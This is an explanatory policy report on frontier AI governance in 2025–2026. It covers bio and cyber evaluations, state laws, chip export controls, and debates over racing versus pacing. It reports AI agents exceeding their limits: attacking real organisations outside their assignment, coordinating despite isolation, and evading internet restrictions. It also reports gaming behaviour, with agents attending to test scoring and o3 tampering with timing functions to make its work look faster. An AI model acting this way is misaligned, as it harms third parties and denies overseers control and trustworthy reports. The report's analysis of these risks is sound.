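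A randomised trial provides some of the best public evidence on biological misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had no such help. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

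If the groups were about equal in size, this means four people against five, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish the work. The leading models had been beating experts on written biology tests, which made many people worry that novices could now do dangerous laboratory work. Those tests seem to have been a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect. So few people finished that a study of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than detect it. It also tested novices with older models, and a trained biologist might get more out of a newer one. Researchers have yet to publish a similar trial with 2026 models.

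The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that new models did better on its cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 predicted. In September it reported on pre-release tests of a version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a fully simulated environment, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

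The result is evidence about both dangers, because the models attacked those targets without being asked to and the same skill would be useful to a criminal. It doesn't show how often this would happen on real networks or with the filters on.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published one of two outside investigations in August, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published the other.

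METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on a real company. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. The agents could therefore do harm without a malicious goal.

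Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

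OpenAI also reported that month that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run.

None of these incidents was a complete loss of control, because people were able to stop the systems. But OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to link it to its own agents, and by then the victim had already disclosed it publicly. Human mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to Anthropic's incidents. A critic could reasonably describe the incidents as security failures at companies that were deliberately testing hacking skills. Supporters of putting safeguards first would answer that a company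 needs good security most when its systems can break out.

The public still depends heavily on the companies for the facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

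California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack might qualify on that ground, depending on what the agents did to avoid being noticed and how a court read the law. A legislature that wanted to learn from near misses would need a broader definition.

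### When limiting access reduces scrutiny

People who support safeguards first can disagree about who should have access to a powerful model. Developers can reduce misuse by offering dangerous abilities only to trusted users, such as security firms that have passed an identity check. OpenAI decided to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. With such limits, criminals have to steal the model, deceive the company or use a weaker model.

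These restrictions don't affect what happens inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. A developer that keeps its best model from the public may still use it to write code, run experiments or train the next model. Loss of control could begin during any of this work.

Limited access also leaves fewer people to find problems, because independent researchers can't report strange behaviour in a model they are not allowed to use. By contrast, anyone can examine the parameters of an open-weight model, but they can also remove its safeguards.

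California's law deals with some of this. A large developer must manage the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, and must send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But these summaries are confidential, and the developer does not have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to others.

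A law can reduce the conflict by giving outsiders enough access to inspect a model without letting them use it freely. Under the Illinois law, auditors may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read these on its premises and take no notes. This carries less risk of leaks than publication and allows more scrutiny than secrecy, but it still relies on a few auditors to notice problems that thousands of researchers might have found.

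Another proposal targets systems that are already misbehaving. Soares reports that some American lawmakers want developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arise. An off switch could help against both dangers, but only if the company still runs the model and someone notices the problem in time. It would not stop stolen or published copies.

### Cost, incumbents, weak tests and delay

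Companies object that every new law adds to the cost of developing AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, which federal officials have tried to override. But the state laws are so similar that a company can reuse most of its compliance work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these laws together amount to a de facto national standard. Latham & Watkins expect developers that already comply in California and New York to need no significant new spending for Illinois for more than a year. That estimate leaves out the audits due in 2028 and the cost of holding back a profitable model, which could be much higher than that of paperwork.

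Another objection is that regulation protects large companies, because Google can pay a team of lawyers more easily than a start-up can. The $500 million revenue threshold in the American states avoids much of this problem, since frontier developers below it mainly have to publish basic information and report incidents. But a growing company faces many new duties once it crosses the threshold. It may also struggle to find an auditor, since Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the expertise in AI safety and the independence that Illinois requires. The EU bases its threshold on computing power, not revenue, so a small company with a large model has many of the same duties as Google.

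Exempting small companies could leave some dangerous models without safeguards. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Cheap distillation makes this more likely.

More fundamentally, a threshold works only if the tests are good. If a model attacks the wrong target in 6.3% of runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the chance of seeing no such attack in 20 runs is 0.937^20, or about 27%. With 100 runs, it falls to about 0.15%. Extra runs cost money and help only if testers have chosen a realistic task. The model may also behave differently in a test. The Centre for Future Generations cites a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with timing functions to make its work look faster than it was. The agents at Hugging Face also paid attention to the scoring.

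Governments also have few people to check the results. The EU unit that evaluates models has a staff of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk, whose newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter complaining that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and New York has opened an evaluation centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. An Illinois auditor will check mainly whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a good result would be weak evidence of safety if the framework was weak.

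These problems justify paying for better tests, and they make it unwise to treat a pass as proof that a model is safe. But a poor test can still be useful when a model fails it. The UK institute's simulation revealed behaviour that OpenAI and its regulators would want to know about, even if it would have missed other kinds.

Critics also argue that safeguards delay useful products, and that governments often can't apply the rules on time. The EU's delay of its rules for "high-risk" AI supports the second complaint. This category covers systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Companies were originally due to follow most of the rules from August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards that companies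 were meant to follow were not ready.

Critics blame the postponement on legislators regulating a technology before they knew how to measure compliance. Companies had prepared for a deadline that then changed, while people affected by automated decisions went without the promised protection. The Centre for Future Generations favours stronger AI governance but warns that the AI Act may be premature and could commit Europe to a regulatory path that doesn't fit how AI develops. The Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend.

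The example is weaker evidence against rules for frontier models. The EU did not postpone those rules, and the AI Office began enforcing them on schedule. High-risk rules need detailed standards for each kind of product because they apply to many companies and uses, whereas frontier rules apply to a few developers whom officials can question directly. The same amendments also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so the EU could still act quickly against a narrow and widely recognized harm.

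California tries to keep its law current by requiring its Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year from January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. If a dangerous model were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the legislature would still have to amend the law to cover it.

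## The case for leadership first

American and European safety laws do not apply to a Chinese developer that builds and uses its models in China. People who put leadership first therefore argue that a country that restrains only its own companies cannot control what its rivals build, and may end up depending on their models.

### Why it matters who leads

Supporters of this position expect the leading country to gain military strength, faster economic growth and the power to set technical rules that others must follow. They also worry about who would hold that power otherwise. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, points out that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Capable AI could do much of that work, which would remove a practical limit on repression.

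On this view, a side that holds back alone hands these advantages to the other. Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people want. The argument assumes that the rival would keep going and could reach the frontier without American models to copy. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, an American pause would slow them down too.

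Supporters also think that the best defence against hostile AI is better AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. The Firefox example is good evidence that building such a model first can help defenders. The head start they need depends on how fast hospitals, banks and power companies install the repairs.

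### How a better model could become lasting power

The argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one. The first step, that more computing power leads to better models, is well supported. For more than a decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power. The United States and its allies have much more computing power than China does. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

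Better models should then speed up AI research, and developers already use their models to help build the next ones. Supporters assume the gains will compound and let the leader pull away. But shortages of chips or electricity could slow the leader, and a follower might copy the results.

The next step is military and economic use. According to Arbel and Tokson, Russia and Ukraine both have drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. AI is therefore already useful in war, but it is an assumption that a country whose models are a few months better would gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic expects governments to deploy new abilities within weeks, but armed forces have usually taken years to adopt new technology.

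The claim that a leader will set global standards is also mostly an assumption. Customers care about price as well as quality, and in Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, China wins much of the world market with slightly worse but cheaper models. A country could therefore have the best models and still lose influence over how other countries use AI.

The last assumption, that the lead will endure, is the one critics attack most.

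### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration made leadership the central aim of its AI policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and says the United States must win it as it won the space race. White & Case's *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy* lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

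On 23 July, the day the government released its *AI Action Plan*, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, because companies need somewhere to run their chips. The plan's website lists a second order from that day, which promotes exports of the American AI "stack", meaning the chips, models and software that customers need to use AI.

The plan includes some safeguards, calling for the government to lead in testing frontier models for national security risks and to invest in biosecurity. But it does not call for Congress to pass a federal AI law, and PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reports that the plan would withhold federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules.

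### Attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Its supporters argue that American companies can't outcompete Chinese ones if they have to follow different rules in every state. Congress and the administration have tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws. The events in the table come mainly from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

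| Date | Attempt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | The department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled |
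| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress did not pass one |
| July 2026 | A draft Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws | Opponents replied that the commission has no such power |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand |

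The House bill came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they had proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's November proposal would make the federal rules a minimum, so California, New York and Illinois could keep any stricter duties. That would protect the state laws but give companies much less of the uniformity they wanted.

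Federal pressure can work without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without opposition but then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, who has since won a state senate seat, opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

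The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that federal pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. As an example of conflicting state laws, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that some require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data those checks need (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

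That is a real conflict, but it concerns online services, and companies could lose money over it without falling behind China in frontier research. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois conflict much less, so the race with China is a weak reason to override those three.

### Chip export controls

Pre-emption is meant to speed up American companies, and chip controls to slow down Chinese ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*.

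Policy has since tightened and then loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials had refused such sales by default, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) they judge each application separately. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips. A product's shipments to China also can't exceed half of its shipments to American users.

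Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

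On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading one training run across several sites.

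National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips a data centre has already installed, if it later rents them to such a company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports.

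Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the parameters of advanced models. The November change therefore tightened access to chips but removed an unenforced restriction on models.

Enforcement will be difficult. Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and smugglers can ignore the licensing system. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Members of both parties have also called for stricter controls in response to suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, helped China obtain restricted chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

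### Anthropic's plan for a lead by 2028

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, before the November rule. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028, compared with several months now. It presents this as one of two scenarios that depend on policy. In the other, the government leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models stay just behind American ones.

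Anthropic wants the government to pursue the larger lead by stopping chip smuggling and remote access and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to make clear in law that distillation without the developer's permission is illegal, help American companies share information about distillation, and promote American AI abroad. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

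Anthropic wants a US lead partly for the sake of safety. It argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would give both more time. Anthropic also expects China to take talks on AI safety more seriously if the United States is well ahead. But others might expect a government that is far behind to refuse any limit that would keep it there.

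The paper also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that it matters who builds the most capable model, though the companies' practices could change.

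None of Anthropic's three policy proposals would require a company to spend the extra time on safety. A developer with an 18-month lead over China could still rush to beat an American competitor. The lead would make it easier to be cautious, but someone would still have to require caution, for example through the threshold laws favored by those who put safeguards first. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its estimates need independent support.

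### Whether to deny technology or spread it

People who agree that the United States should lead disagree about how. Anthropic would keep China from getting the best chips and models. Others would sell American technology as widely as possible, so that the rest of the world comes to depend on it.

Nvidia has made the second argument for years. When the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, the company said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" (quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its chief executive, Huang, has said selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. An industry letter of July 2026 argued for spreading American chips and American open-weight models worldwide. On this view, sales pay for research, and developers who learn to build on American products are likely to keep using them.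 A ban leaves Huawei a large market where its strongest competitor can't sell.

Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in its own chip industry years before the controls, and would continue even if it could buy from Nvidia. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If that is right, sales to China would add to its computing power without keeping it dependent on American chips for long. Nvidia also has a financial interest in being allowed to sell to China.

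When American developers publish an open-weight model, they give up some of their lead in capability to gain users abroad. A company in Brazil or Kenya may prefer a model it can run on its own computers, and if American developers don't offer one, it can use a Chinese one. But Chinese developers can download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else. Anthropic also objects to Chinese open-weight models because of the risk of misuse, and that objection applies equally to American ones.

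The administration has tried to combine the two approaches. It promotes exports to friendly countries, considers selling China chips below the top tier, and restricts the best ones. The November rule's exemption for American companies fits this compromise, because an American cloud provider in Malaysia can serve local customers while Washington keeps some control over who uses the chips. The rule puts Malaysian and Singaporean companies at a disadvantage, because they need licences that their American competitors don't. Some of them may look for Chinese suppliers.

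### Criticisms of the race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first and asks whether removing safety rules serves it. Abiri says it does only if three conditions hold: the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow developers down significantly, and being first adds more security than a lightly regulated race takes away.

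On the first condition, Abiri cites a public ranking based on users' comparisons of AI answers, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model comparable to ones that cost American companies around $100 million, though Abiri concedes that its total development costs were probably much higher.

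Users' preferences are an imperfect measure of a lead, because a model may write answers that users like just as much and still be much worse at hacking or research. Anthropic also explains the narrow gap differently. It thinks Chinese companies kept up through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so the government should close those routes. A wider gap after the November rule takes hold would support Anthropic's account. If the gap stays the same, either the rule has failed or computing power matters less than Anthropic thinks.

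On the second condition, Abiri argues that good regulation need not slow innovation. The median time for American officials to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40% for companies in a supervised testing scheme. These examples show that regulators work faster when they are well run, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. Abiri also notes that China has binding rules, and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. This evidence undermines the claim that Chinese companies face no restrictions, but it also suggests that a review can use up much of a lead of only several months.

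On the third condition, Abiri argues that a race without safeguards first spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, then for biological weapons, and eventually leads developers to deploy AGI they can't control. This criticism applies to Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment, but less to people who want both a lead and testing. Chip controls don't require American developers to skip safety work, though they have costs, including about $8 billion in lost sales for Nvidia in one quarter of 2025.

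Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that AI development is a race. The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but AI has no such finish line. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, and that any lesser advantage would be temporary.

They add that moving faster can help the follower. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked, but the release still showed that the approach was worth pursuing. Export controls can't stop competitors from learning that, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

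Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, so the dispute is about how much a temporary lead is worth. Arbel and Tokson think that a lead is worth having, as in any other important industry, and that governments should weigh it against the harm from unsafe products. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and practical skill. That makes chipmaking equipment a better place to defend a lead than the models.

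Recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead very valuable. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. A country six months ahead then has systems that can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's systems can. If AI research speeds up so much that the length doubles every month, the same six-month lead amounts to six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such growth would last, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns and AI needs hardware and electricity. If growth slowed again, the gap would shrink and the follower would have time to catch up.

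The possibility of a decisive lead is also dangerous because a government that expects to become permanently weaker than its rival might attack while it still can, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The temptation to attack is greatest before the rival has secured its lead, so the danger remains even if some strategists are right that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace by making it foolish for the weaker side to fight. Arbel and Tokson would reduce the danger through international agreements on military AI and shared safety standards, and would also consider limiting the pace of frontier development.

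## The case for slowing or stopping

Arbel and Tokson treat a limit on the pace of AI development as one option among several. Others make it their main demand, because they doubt that tests and audits can keep up with systems that improve every few months. They disagree about what to limit and for how long.

### Prohibition, pacing and delayed release

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's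 *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Companies could keep selling today's models under the ban. But the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, how to measure consensus, or when work on a better chatbot would count as work on superintelligence.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have drafted an international agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used for training, track AI chips and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. MIRI's leaders believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they would keep the ban until people understood how to build one safely.

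The employees' letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for much less. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They are therefore asking for the ability to slow down, and can disagree about whether to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

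Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must start slowing the growth of capabilities now, though he does not want them to stop training models. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, has compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes this comparison and adds that most of the letter's signatories want progress at least as fast as their opponents expect, but fear a sudden acceleration far beyond that.

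A developer can also delay the release of a finished model and keep working on the next one. The essay *America First* points out that delaying releases need not slow progress inside the company much. A delay gives banks and hospitals time to repair their software before criminals get a new hacking tool.

| Demand | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
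| Prohibition | Development of superintelligence | Governments, under a treaty in MIRI's version | Scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Pacing | How fast frontier capabilities grow | Companies at first, with outside evaluators checking them, and later governments | No fixed end; companies move on as safety work catches up |
| Delayed release | Access to a finished model | The developer, or a regulator that can refuse permission | Good enough test results or safeguards |

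A delayed release, like other limits on access, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack began inside OpenAI. Pacing might have given the company more time to build a secure testing environment. A prohibition might or might not have covered the agents involved, depending on how a treaty defined research towards superintelligence.

### Why time might be worth buying

The argument for any slowdown starts from the gap between what AI systems can do and how well people understand them. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he does not calculate how likely this is.

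Automated research could widen the gap. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude was responsible for more than 90% of the company's new code in September. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does 90% of the work of building its successor.

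The effect of automation on safety depends on how much it speeds up safety research compared with AI development. Suppose safety researchers need eight months to understand a new model. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the newest model by then handles tasks four times as long as the model they have just understood. If automation cuts the doubling time to two months, the newest model handles tasks 16 times as long. But if AI also helped researchers understand the model in four months instead of eight, the newest model would again handle tasks only four times as long. In a November post that thezvi quotes in full, Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for safety research but warns that people may not be able to trust its work.

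The last step in the argument is that people would use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about the risks of advanced AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can study real cases of cheating and deception.

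A developer could always use this reasoning to argue for slowing down a little later, because if researchers learn more from more capable models, next year's models will be better subjects than this year's. Amodei's answer depends on the critical level being close. People who think it is decades away could accept everything else he says and still prefer to slow down later.

A slowdown could also give governments more time to act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that companies may have to pace development so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

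### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's first step is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Without these evaluators, a company that promised to slow down could secretly carry on, and its competitors would have little reason to keep their own promises.

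Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see how a company trains its models may be unable to tell whether the company has slowed down.

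The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, since some of these agreements could be illegal. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China, to the extent that each side could verify it. Amodei doesn't insist on this order.

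In November, Amodei (2026) set out a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they had obeyed the new law.

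To slow AI development, a government would have to choose what to limit. It could cap the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure, but developers also improve models through better methods, so capabilities could keep rising under the cap. It could instead limit how much AI research a system may do without human supervision. This would address Amodei's concern more directly, but inspectors would have to rely on company records. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has called for companies to report to the government how much of the research process they have automated.

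thezvi also doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to cheat. He complains that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. An independent audit could expose the difference, but only if the auditor may look at both.

### Slowing only by as much as the lead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can spend six months on extra safety work and still lead by three, provided that Chinese developers maintain their current pace. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead, of which companies might spend six months making their systems safe.

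The condition explains why he wants to slow American companies and restrict Chinese ones at the same time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs much the same limits on chips and distillation as Anthropic's May paper, and better protection against model theft. If these measures extend the American lead, companies could use the extra time to proceed more cautiously.

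Critics attack the condition from both sides. *AI* (2026), from the conservative American website The Patriot Post, argues that Amodei's own case shows why slowing down is nearly impossible. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump, who responded to the essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in how Amodei talks about China. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, yet he seems to assume that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. If nobody can control them, it matters less who builds them first.

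Amodei partly answers this in the passage that Bauschard quotes. He gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead: Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, or they might keep control and use it to dominate democracies militarily. He can consistently fear both outcomes because nobody knows which would happen. His assumption that American companies are "carefully preventing" loss of control is harder to defend after the summer's incidents.

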